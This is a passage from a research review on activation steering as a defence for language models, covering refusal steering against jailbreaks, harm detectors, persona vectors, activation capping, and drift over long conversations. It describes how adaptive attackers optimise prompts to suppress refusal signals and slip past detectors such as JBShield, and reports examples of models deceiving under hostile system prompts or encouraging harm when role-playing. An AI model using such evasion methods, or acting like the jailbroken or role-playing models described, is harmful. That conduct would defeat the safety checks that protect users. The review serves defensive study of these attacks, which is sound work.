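In the worked example, the steering vector always points the right way and only the distance varies. A change of direction is a different problem. Suppose refusal in the new context depends on a direction 60 degrees away from the steering vector. Only half of the push then moves the model toward refusal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. A push of 2.5 would move the weaker jailbreak from 3 to 4.25, and the model would still answer. A stronger push could make up the shortfall, but it would also push the model further in directions unrelated to refusal, which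 might damage the text.

Both the instruction vectors and the vectors Ball and colleagues used capture how the prompt changed the model's state, and both restored refusal. Cancelling that change may work better than adding a standard refusal vector, but the instruction-vector result comes from a single model with 1.7 billion parameters, much smaller than most of those in the jailbreak tests.

### Matching the push to the request

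If no fixed push suits every request, a deployer can vary it. AdaSteer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses two measurements. The first is the request's position along the refusal direction. The second is its position along a harmfulness direction, which they build by comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model answers. The edit is:

h ← h + λ_r·v_r + λ_c·v_c

Here v_r pushes toward refusal and v_c pushes back toward answering. The strength λ_r grows as a request gets further from refusal, and λ_c grows as it looks more harmless. The harmlessness measurement separates requests that the refusal measurement does not. On Llama-3.1-8B, the seven kinds of jailbreak averaged between −13 and −26 for harmlessness, while the three sets of harmless requests averaged between 6 and 18.

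Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer with several other defences. Surgical refines the refusal vector but applies it to every request. Conditional activation steering (CAST) steers by a fixed amount, and only when a request resembles known harmful ones. Each cell in the table gives the average success rate of the seven attacks, followed by the share of harmless requests that sound alarming and that the model failed to answer fully.

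| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% / 6% | 59% / 5% | 70% / 14% |
| Surgical | 24% / 18% | 60% / 5% | 21% / 10% |
| CAST | 37% / 5% | 58% / 4% | 66% / 18% |
| AdaSteer | 8% / 2% | 8% / 9% | 14% / 7% |

(The figure of 55% for undefended Llama is the average of the seven separate rates in the paper, whose printed average implies 62%.)

AdaSteer did much better against attacks on all three models and increased over-refusal only on Qwen. Its second vector kept over-refusal low. Without that vector, attack success on Llama stayed at 8%, but the share of harmless requests left unanswered rose from 2% to 26%. CAST stopped few attacks on Qwen and Gemma. Zhao and colleagues explain that it separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones, but jailbreaks look too much like the harmless ones.

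AdaSteer's settings come partly from a small set of jailbreaks, separate from the test prompts, so the method may do worse against a kind of attack unlike any in that set.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, avoid a threshold altogether. They replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, so that the push depends on the state:

h ← h + λΔh

Δ is chosen so that, for a request with activations h, Δh is close to zero if the request is harmless and close to the refusal vector r if it is harmful. It does this by responding only to directions in which the activations on harmless requests stay near zero. In a toy model with two numbers, suppose harmless requests always have 0 as their second number and a harmful one sits at (2, 1). If Δ turns (x, y) into (0, 3y), the harmless requests get no push and the harmful one gets a push of 3. A jailbreak that moved the harmful request to (2,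 0.2) would reduce its push to 0.6.

The toy model shows where such a method could fail. The method no longer penalises harmless requests, but its strength depends on the user's text, so a prompt that makes a harmful request look harmless also weakens the steering.

### What the harm detector contributes

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, separated the effect of steering toward refusal from that of deciding when to steer. Most of their tests used Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. A simple classifier checks the activations once per prompt, and if it detects harm, the method steers the model toward refusal for the whole answer.

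| Defence | Dictated opening words | Role-play | Fictional framing | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12% |
| Push on every prompt | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86% |
| Push only when the detector fires | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12% |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. The push toward refusal provides all of the protection, but it is selective only because of the detector. Without the detector, the model refused 86% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, which would make it useless for many purposes.

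The unchanged over-refusal rate of 12% makes steering look better than it is, because the harmless test prompts resembled those used to train the detector. On a harder, unfamiliar set, the steered model refused 46.3% of harmless requests. The detector fired on only 21% of them, so many of the refusals probably came from the model's existing tendency to refuse rather than from steering.

A much simpler defence worked just as well. When Bosco and Srinivasan had the same detector trigger a fixed refusal message, with no steering, it stopped about as many attacks and refused 47.5% of the harder harmless requests. If a deployer trusts the detector, a fixed message has the advantage that no prompt can override it. Any advantage of steering would have to come from uncertain cases, where weaker steering might make the model more careful without forcing a refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan didn't test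 that, and they present their method as evidence about how refusal works, not as a better defence.

Role-play was the hardest attack to stop. On Falcon-Mamba, suppressing a second direction, linked to the persona, cut the attack's success rate from 81.5% to 17.5%, but this failed on two other models. On Mistral-7B, ordinary refusal steering had no effect on role-play, although it cut the success rate of attacks that dictate the reply's opening words from 98% to 14%.

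The source of the vector also mattered a great deal. A direction estimated from what a layer adds to the residual stream worked well, whether the researchers applied it to that addition or to the stream itself. A direction estimated from the accumulated stream and applied at the same strength left attack success at 100% on Falcon-Mamba and 48% on Mistral. This difference may help explain why refusal steering works in some studies and fails in others, but it isn't a general rule, since Ball and colleagues got good results with vectors from the accumulated stream.

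That 100% figure is also hard to interpret. In the same paper, CAST left attack success at 100% too, but only about one in ten of its answers to jailbreaks was coherent. Steering had reduced the rest to repetitive text, which the automatic judge counted as compliance. The SafeEdit benchmark does the opposite and counts broken answers as successful defences.

### Attackers who aim at the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that nobody had revised to beat the steering. Ball and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and the SafeEdit tests of Steering Target Atoms all used existing jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and changes the prompt until the jailbreak succeeds.

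AlphaSteer held up fairly well against an attacker with full access to the model. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time without steering, 20.5% with a fixed refusal vector and 4.5% with AlphaSteer. The fixed vector roughly halved the success rate, so this attacker did not fully cancel the steering despite knowing about it.

The results for JBShield are less encouraging. This defence checks the activations for signals of harmful content and of a jailbreak, and changes the model's internal state when it finds both. Its developers reported 0% attack success in some settings. Derya and Sunar then optimised prompts on Llama-3-8B to suppress both refusal and the harmful-content signal. Their attacks got past the detector and produced harmful answers 46.2% of the time on average, and succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against the full defence. Rebuilding the detector with more examples didn't fix the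 problem.

Derya and Sunar's replacement detector is harder to fool because it compares the refusal signal across several layers and tokens, where an attack tends to leave an inconsistent pattern. An attacker who knew exactly how it worked and used 13 times as much computation succeeded at most 7% of the time.

Bosco and Srinivasan's results suggest that the detector is more vulnerable than the steering itself. Optimising prompts against steering that was always on failed, but the same approach raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3% on a transformer with the detector in place. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on all 100 attack prompts and success stayed at 1%. On another model, one well-known role-play template hid every harmful request from the detector without any optimisation.

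Steering every request makes the model refuse too often. Steering only the requests that a detector flags as harmful keeps the model useful, but an attacker can then try to get past the detector by making a harmful request look harmless.

*CounterSteer*, the defence against hidden instructions, partly avoids this choice. It is always on, but it edits only the tokens of tool results, where the model usually has no reason to obey instructions. Attackers who had the exact vector and optimised against it succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases, though attackers who reworded one class of attack succeeded far more often. Refusal steering can't easily use this approach, because harmful and harmless requests both arrive in the user's message.

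## Whether persona steering withstands role-play and hostile system prompts

A role-play prompt can get past a model's refusals by assigning it a character, such as a fraudster, who would have no reason to refuse. Refusal steering can work poorly against such prompts, and in Bosco and Srinivasan's tests it had no effect on role-play in Mistral-7B. Persona steering targets the character instead, pushing the model toward a trait such as honesty or toward its default persona as a helpful assistant. In tests on open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, it usually undid more than half of the effect of a hostile role or system prompt, but rarely all of it.

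### Vectors built from opposing instructions

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in July 2025. A persona vector is a difference of means, like a CAA vector, but it comes from whole written answers instead of answer letters. *The Assistant Axis* describes the procedure:

1. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one asking for a trait and the other for its opposite. For impoliteness, one prompt asks for harsh answers and the other for respectful ones.
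2. The target model answers the same questions under both prompts.
3. A judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the researchers keep only traits on which the two prompts produced clearly different answers.
4. They average the residual stream over the tokens of each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

A persona vector v is the model's average activation under the favourable prompt (μ₊) minus its average under the opposing prompt (μ₋). Adding v at a strength of 1 under the opposing prompt therefore moves the average activation to what the favourable prompt would have produced (μ₋ + v = μ₊). This gives persona vectors an advantage over vectors built from plain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that plain-prompt vectors fit worst when an instruction changes the model's behaviour most.

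The equation describes only averages at one layer, though, and later layers can still attend to the hostile prompt. A prompt unlike the ones used to build the vector may also shift the model's activations further or in another direction.

Safety training can prevent a deployer from building a vector to suppress a trait, because building one requires examples of the model showing that trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write any examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil". They then took a vector from a fine-tuned version with weaker safeguards and added it to the original model, and the original model's average evil score reached about 62 out of 100 in the best setting. A deployer could presumably subtract the same vector to suppress the trait, but Zeng and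 colleagues didn't test that.

### One direction for the default persona

*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) looks for a single direction that separates a model's default persona from every other character. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role. The average activation over answers that played the role became that role's vector. The same questions with a neutral system prompt, or none, gave the default state. The axis is then:

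v = average default state − average of the fully role-playing vectors

The researchers also computed the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without labeling which persona was the default. This direction was similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, near the default persona, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training, had almost the same main direction. Chat training therefore seems to move a model toward one region of an existing range of characters, and a role-play prompt can move it back out.

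The researchers tested resistance to role-play with 1,100 pairs of a system prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. Each system prompt assigned the model a character likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of the questions without these system prompts and 65.3–88.5% with them, depending on the model.

Adding the vector at every token in a middle layer substantially reduced the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and in some models, because the steered models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. When a prompt cast Llama as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, the unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered one suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering was less effective in another printed example, where Gemma, playing an activist who encourages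 self-harm as protest, still wrote that drastic measures are sometimes necessary before it recommended seeking help.

### Activation capping

Activation capping sets a minimum for the model's position along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of the state h along it, and τ is the floor. If τ is 5 and a role-play prompt has lowered the component to 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the edit adds 3v and raises the component to 5. If the component is 7, the minimum is 0 and the edit changes nothing. The table uses invented numbers to compare capping with a fixed push of 3.

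| Prompt | Component before | After a fixed push of 3 | After capping at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Role-play | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More forceful role-play | −4 | −1 | 5 |

When the component ⟨h, v⟩ is below the floor τ, capping adds τ − ⟨h, v⟩, so the correction grows by as much as the prompt's push does. Capping adds 3 against the first role-play prompt and 9 against the second, while the fixed vector adds 3 to both and leaves the gap of 6 between them. In the additive model, a user can outweigh a fixed vector by supplying more text, but no amount of text can take this component below the floor at a capped layer, though it can still change the state in other directions.

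The results suggest that these other directions matter. The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with several floors and ranges of layers, and had to cap many layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a floor close to the average for the model's default answers. Harmful responses to the role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Performance held up on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved a few scores.

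After a 60% cut, a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of the jailbreaks would still do so for about 32%, at least seven times the rate for the same kind of question without a jailbreak. The reduction could be smaller on new prompts, because the researchers chose the layers and floor using their results on these jailbreaks. They did not test attackers who revised their prompts to get around the cap.

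Another experiment helps explain why so many attacks still worked. The researchers had Qwen, Llama and Gemma answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first answer was from the default persona, the more often the second was harmful. But the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so position along the axis accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. An attacker might therefore get around the cap with a harmful character who otherwise resembles an assistant.

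### Drift without an attacker

Models can also leave their default persona without anyone trying to make them, which researchers call persona drift. *The Assistant Axis* measured this in conversations of up to 15 turns, with three language models playing the users and 100 conversations for each combination of subject, target model and simulated user. All three target models drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user, but stayed close to their default persona in coding and most writing conversations.

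Where the model's next answer fell along the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved since the previous one. A change of subject can therefore bring a model back. In one conversation, a jailbreak cast Qwen as a broker of insider-trading tips, and Qwen gave unethical advice for several turns. After the user asked some ordinary how-to questions, Qwen returned to its default range and refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs.

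The researchers replayed this conversation and three others with the same user messages but with capping on. As the broker, the capped Qwen refused or suggested legal alternatives. In another conversation, a user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped one was more measured and encouraged healthier behaviour. Without capping, Qwen had also promised an isolated user exclusive companionship, and Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, both suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

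These replays are illustrations, so they don't show how often capping would help. Keeping the user's messages fixed also makes the test easier, because a real user who disliked the more cautious answers might have pushed harder. Simulated users may differ from real ones in other ways.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to the strongest models. None of the three models was a frontier model, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b toward evil, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content and then refused. A reasoning model might resist a hostile persona in the same way, with or without steering.

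*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted substantially, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. Coding had been among the most stable subjects in the 15-turn conversations, so short tests may miss drift that appears in longer work. Compacting the conversation did not reliably reset the persona, but a single "anchor" largely restored the intended tone. Whether capping would work as well on these models is unknown.

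### System prompts that order the opposite

Opposing instructions can also come from the system prompt, for example when one company builds a product on another company's hosted model. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026). In their honesty test, the system prompt described a mistake the model had supposedly made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The hostile version ended with an order to deflect, and the benign version with an order to report truthfully. In a second test, the hostile prompt instructed the model to be dismissive toward people in distress.

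They built each steering vector from 50 training scenarios, with answers the model gave under both kinds of prompt. A classifier trained on the activations supplied the vector's direction and a boundary between good and bad states. They then compared three edits:

- The fixed method adds the same vector to every token.
- The target method changes only tokens below the boundary and moves them all to one chosen point above it.
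- The mirror method also changes only tokens below the boundary, but moves each one further above it the further below it started.

Suppose the boundary is 5 and the target is 8. The target method moves a token at 3 to 8, and the mirror method reflects it across the boundary to 7. For a token at −2, the results are 8 and 12 respectively. Like capping, both methods make a larger correction when the prompt pushes the token lower, but they move it past the boundary, while capping stops at the floor. Herbster and colleagues multiplied the mirror correction by three or four in their best settings.

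The table gives average scores out of 100 for honesty and compassion.

| Condition | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Fixed, all tokens | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Fixed, answer only | 38 | 62 | 45 | 60 |
| Target, all tokens | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
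| Target, answer only | 42 | 62 | 47 | 58 |
| Mirror, all tokens | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |
| Mirror, answer only | 42 | 62 | 39 | 58 |

Steering every token restored most of the lost compassion, but honesty recovered less consistently. Many steered answers probably still left something out, since a score between 60 and 75 on the judge's scale means partial disclosure.

Steering only the answer worked much less well, especially for honesty. The model has already processed the hostile instruction and stored keys and values for it before it starts to answer. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the instruction before the answer begins. A deployer who steers only generated text, perhaps to avoid changing how the model processes the prompt, may therefore lose much of the defence.

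The fixed method also needed more strength than the simple equation for persona vectors implies. A strength of 1 equals the average difference between answers under the two prompts, which should cancel the hostile one. The best strengths for steering all tokens were 4 and 5 for honesty and 2 and 3 for compassion. One plausible reason is that the hostile prompt still influences the layers above the edit.

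Steering that strongly also made Llama's answers worse in other ways. They scored 87 to 89 for coherence under honesty steering, compared with 95 under the benign prompt. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, Llama scored 82.2% without steering. Honesty steering lowered this by about 13 points with the fixed method, 16 with the target method and 3 with the mirror method. The target method lowered it most because many harmless tokens in Llama fall below the honesty boundary, and the method moves all of them the full distance to the target. The mirror method barely changes tokens just below the boundary. It preserved Llama's abilities best but restored the least honesty, so selective steering reduced the trade-off between honesty and ability without removing it.

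The benefits lasted through five-turn conversations about a concealed failure and ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. All three methods kept honesty or compassion well above the unsteered level under the hostile prompt. But the fixed method became repetitive. In the ten-turn conversations with Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. The mirror method produced the least repetition.

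Herbster and colleagues chose the layers and strengths using the same test prompts on which they report results, which probably makes all three methods look better than they are. However, the honesty vector also worked on tests they hadn't built it for. On MASK, a benchmark in which models are pressured to contradict their own beliefs, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. In a version of the game Among Us, where two "impostors" must lie to win, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. The vector therefore captures something broader than the wording of the hostile prompts. But the researchers compared steering only with unsteered models, so it isn't clear whether a written reminder to be honest would have worked as well.

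### Traits the model already has

Steering may have little effect on traits that safety training already encourages, such as honesty and compassion. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues (not the team behind V-Steer) measured 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering hardly changed the traits these models show by default, including empathy, trustworthiness and all nine traits related to working as an agent. The agent traits rose by an average of 3.8 points out of 100 in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss. Steering had its largest effects on styles the models normally avoid, such as hyperbole, sycophancy and making things up.

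Part of this result comes from the definitions. In the study, a trait counts as "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and rises by no more than 10 points with it. A trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, however strong the vector is.

Steering had more room to improve honesty in the hostile-prompt experiments. Under the benign prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 93 for honesty, so steering could have added at most 7 points. The hostile prompt reduced the score to 24, and steering then added about 50. A vector that seems useless on ordinary prompts may therefore still help against an opposing one. Zeng and colleagues didn't use opposing prompts, so their audit can't show which default traits steering would restore.

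Of 171 pairs of vectors added together in Qwen3-8B, 40 substantially weakened both traits, and none of those 40 included a natural trait. When one trait was natural, the other sometimes weakened. Natural, or default, traits may therefore resist a competing vector fairly well. They don't necessarily resist a competing instruction, since a single closing instruction was enough to make a much larger model dishonest.

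### The default persona in other languages

Most persona steering uses vectors built from English text, but users can write in other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. They used a smaller set of 30 roles and 50 questions, which reproduced the published English axis almost exactly.

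The axes in the other 30 languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.743 with the English one, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs 0.886, so random variation explains little of the difference between languages. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one. At a similarity of 0.378, an English vector of length 10 moves the model only 3.8 units along the Swahili axis.

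These differences affected behaviour much less than one would expect from the geometry. Yoo and colleagues combined a well-known jailbreak, which tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, with 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages, including Swahili. Steering toward the Assistant reduced the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Each language's own axis worked slightly better than the English one, but the advantage was statistically significant at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. At high strengths, the two worked about equally well.

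Language may matter more for activation capping, because the floor depends on where the model's activations normally fall along the axis. In English, the average default state is above the floor that *The Assistant Axis* recommends, so capping would leave it unchanged. In all 30 other languages, it is below that floor, and generally further below in languages with less text on the web. A floor set in English would therefore change ordinary answers in those languages, even without any attempt to manipulate the model. Yoo and colleagues inferred this from the unsteered activations and did not run capping, so its effect on those answers is unknown.

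## Whether steering lasts through long answers and conversations

Written prompts and steering both work less well over a long conversation, but often in different ways. A model tends to stop following an instruction it read many turns ago, while a simple steering vector can keep its effect but ruin the writing. In the two main tests, the best steering methods outlasted an instruction given only once. In the one test that repeated the instruction at every turn, prompting worked about as well as steering. Neither test included attempts to undo the steering.

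### Why length could favour either side

A system prompt influences each new token through attention, which divides a fixed total weight among everything in the context. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) works out the simplest case, in which a model attends equally to every token. The prompt's share of attention would then shrink as 1/t, where t is the context length. A 100-token safety prompt would get 10% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 10,000-token one.

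Real models attend unevenly, and some tokens get a lot of attention weight while carrying little information about the prompt. The paper therefore treats attention weights as an unreliable guide to how much influence a prompt still has. Behaviour does still change with length. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that this drift need not keep getting worse, and models it as a random process that settles at a stable level. If that is right, a safety prompt loses some of its effect early on and keeps the rest.

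The deployer's software adds the steering vector again at every token, so steering doesn't rely on the model attending to an old passage. This should help against a hostile instruction that appears once near the start, since the influence of early text fades as the conversation gets longer. It should help less against a user who repeats the demand in every message, because the opposing instructions then accumulate.

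### Steered tokens stay in the cache

The effects of steering also build up from token to token. To save computation, a model stores each token's keys and values in the key-value cache, where later tokens read them. Steering a token at one layer changes the keys and values stored for it at the layers above. Later tokens read those altered entries and are also steered themselves. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that small edits can compound in this way into "oversteering", which damages the text.

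A toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose steering shifts each token by 1, and each token also shifts by a fraction c of the average shift of all earlier tokens. The table gives the total shift. Twenty answers of 300 tokens each come to 6,000 tokens.

| Fraction picked up (c) | Token 10 | Token 100 | Token 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.3 |

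If c is 0.5, the shift levels off at twice the intended size, and if c is 1, it keeps growing. In both cases, a deployer who chose the steering strength by looking at short answers would steer too hard later on. A model steered toward refusal might then refuse more and more harmless requests as a conversation continues. Belitsky and colleagues offer compounding as an intuition and did not measure it over a conversation, so the real value of c is unknown.

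Their alternative is to edit the cache once. After the model has processed the prompt, they add steering vectors to the keys and values stored at every layer for a single token near the end of the prompt, then let the model write without further steering. The stored entries don't pass through any more layers, so the edits can't compound from one layer to the next. The researchers used this method to get small models to reason step by step. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%; with ordinary steering, accuracy was 74.2%. On school maths problems, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.2%.

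In a long conversation, this method probably solves one problem but creates another. A single edited token competes for attention with every later token, so its influence could fade much as a prompt's does.

### Twenty turns after one instruction

In October 2026, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, followed steered conversations for 20 turns. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), tries to remove everything from a vector except the target concept. It starts with the difference between the average activation for the concept (μ_t) and the average across all the concepts in the dataset (μ_G). It then keeps only part of that difference:

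v = P(μ_t − μ_G)

P projects onto directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do. In one check, the researchers drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic so that an ordinary vector would pick up the topic along with the concept. The score fell by 46% for the vector without the projection and by 12% for CCS.

The long conversations used Qwen3-8B and five concepts, including islands, mathematical operations and pharmaceutical terms. There were 30 conversations per method, each with an ordinary request followed by 19 generic follow-up questions that made sense only in context. Another language model judged whether each reply was fluent and whether it contained the concept. The table compares the averages for the first three and last three turns.

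| Method | Contains the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT (moves activations at several layers) | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

The model given a system prompt always wrote fluently but mentioned the concept less often. With CAA, the model mentioned the concept as often as before but got stuck in repetitive loops. The fixed vector in Herbster and colleagues' ten-turn conversations also made answers repetitive.

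Xenos and colleagues attribute the decline to the cache. Their test can't confirm this because the steered text also stays in the conversation, and any repetition in it may lead the model to keep repeating itself. Researchers could separate the two causes by clearing the cache after each turn and having the model process the same conversation again without steering.

CCS was ahead of the system prompt by the end, 80% to 71%, but the evidence for its lead is weak. Each percentage comes from 90 replies (three turns in each of 30 conversations), so the gap is about eight replies. After the first turn, the judge also no longer checked whether replies addressed the user's request, so a fluent paragraph about islands would count as a success even if the user had asked about something else. And the system prompt was a single sentence that the model saw once.

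The researchers chose each method's strength from the first turn alone. This put steering at a disadvantage, because a strength that suits one turn may be too high over twenty. They suggest that conversations of more than 20 turns might need a strength that decreases over time.

### Repeating the instruction at every turn

*DIAL* (2026), also from October, includes the fairer comparison. The method, DIAL, trains a small add-on network that steers a model toward whatever instruction the network receives as text. Training uses the model's own predictions for the next token, with the instruction in the prompt (π_prompted) and without it (π_base). At a chosen level α, the steered model should match:

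π_α ∝ π_base^(1−α) · π_prompted^α

At α = 1, the target is what the model would do with the instruction in its prompt. At α = 2, the target doubles the instruction's effect on the log-odds. If the instruction raises the log-odds of one word over another from −2 to 1, a gain of 3, the target log-odds are 4, a gain of 6.

At each token, DIAL's network chooses a direction and a floor, and raises the model's activation along that direction if it is below the floor, much as activation capping does. The network attends only to the instruction and the 16 most recent states, so the instruction never competes with the whole conversation for attention. In effect, DIAL repeats the instruction at every token, which puts a prompt that appears only once at a disadvantage in the comparison.

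For each concept, the researchers put ten separate requests into one conversation and gave every reply a score from 0 to 2 that combined concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows the overall scores at turn 10.

| Method | Instruction given once | Instruction repeated every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| DIAL | 0.75 | n/a |
| Prompt and DIAL together | n/a | 1.47 |

DIAL scored three times as high as a prompt given once, but a repeated prompt scored much higher than DIAL alone. Using DIAL and the repeated prompt together scored highest, though not by much.

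The low score for the single prompt may have little to do with the length of the conversation. Its concept score had already fallen from 1.44 to 0.64 by the second turn. The instruction was in the first user message, so the model may have applied it only to that request. Xenos and colleagues put their instruction in the system prompt and asked for the concept "throughout your responses", and its effect lasted far better.

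DIAL weakened too, although it acted at every token. From the second turn to the tenth, it scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked separately. Unlike CAA, it lost much of the concept itself, whose score fell from 1.55 to 0.69. Training DIAL with one to four unrelated turns before half of the requests largely fixed this. It then scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation, about as well as the repeated prompt, but took three times as much computing time to train. Other steering methods may also fade partly because they are built only on single-turn examples.

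The deployer's software can easily repeat a prompt by adding a reminder to every message. That solves the problem of length, but the user can still contradict each reminder, which is how the appended prompt failed in the tests by Wu and colleagues. *DIAL* doesn't include an opposing prompt, and the researchers caution that the method is not a verified safety mechanism.

### What a fixed vector leaves out

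A deployer might try to keep a system prompt from losing its influence by turning it into a vector. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested a close equivalent on Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. Jumle recorded how a user's statement, such as "I can't stand jazz music", changed the activations in late layers, then added that change back in a later conversation that didn't include the statement.

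Jumle argues that storing a statement as a vector must lose information. When the statement is in the prompt, attention recomputes its effect for each question. A stored vector averages those effects, so it keeps only what is the same for every question. The results mostly fit this argument. The models correctly used a stored fact, such as a dog's name, in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. At higher steering strengths, they often just repeated the name.

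Broad preferences such as vegetarianism persisted somewhat better. On a scale from −1 to 1, the vector moved replies in the right direction by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 for the written statement. Doubling the vector's strength made 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's incoherent, although other judge models rated fewer replies incoherent.

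Safety rules probably differ in the same way. "Be honest" means much the same thing in every conversation, so a steering vector could implement it. A rule against giving dosage advice to anyone who has said they are under 18 depends on a fact about the user, so it would work better in the prompt.

Steering with a prohibition can also backfire. When Jumle built a vector by comparing a statement of dislike with no statement, the models recommended the disliked thing more often. Comparing it with the opposite statement ("I'm a huge jazz fan") made them recommend it less often. A vector made by comparing "never discuss weapons" with no instruction might therefore make a model more likely to discuss weapons. This doesn't always happen, since Wang and colleagues compared safety prompts with a blank space and still got vectors that stopped jailbreaks.

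### Long prompts written as attacks

Many-shot jailbreaks rely on long prompts filled with fake exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried to protect Llama-3.1-8B from attacks containing up to 48 of these exchanges, about as many as fit in the 8,192-token context they used.

They used steering to try to help the model tell its own words from the attacker's, rather than to make it refuse. They hoped it would then stop treating the fake assistant as itself. One vector came from earlier work on how the model recognises text it has written. Two others came from comparing activations on the user's and the assistant's parts of a conversation. They added the vectors to both the input tokens and the answer, at many layers and with several ways of setting the strength.

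Every version of the steering was either too weak to affect the jailbreak or disrupted the model's ability to learn from any examples, including harmless ones. Ackerman and Panickssery then trained the model with the vectors in place, in case it needed to learn their meaning, but this didn't reliably beat ordinary fine-tuning. They give no figures for any of the steering experiments.

Fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples worked very well without vectors. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, only 3% or 4% of the original model's replies were appropriate, depending on the judge, compared with 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. Training also reduced over-refusal, and the model could still learn a harmless task from examples. After training, the likelihood of a bad answer rose less as the number of examples increased. In the crossover formula, this is closer to lowering γ,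 the force of each example, than to adding a constant push in the opposite direction.

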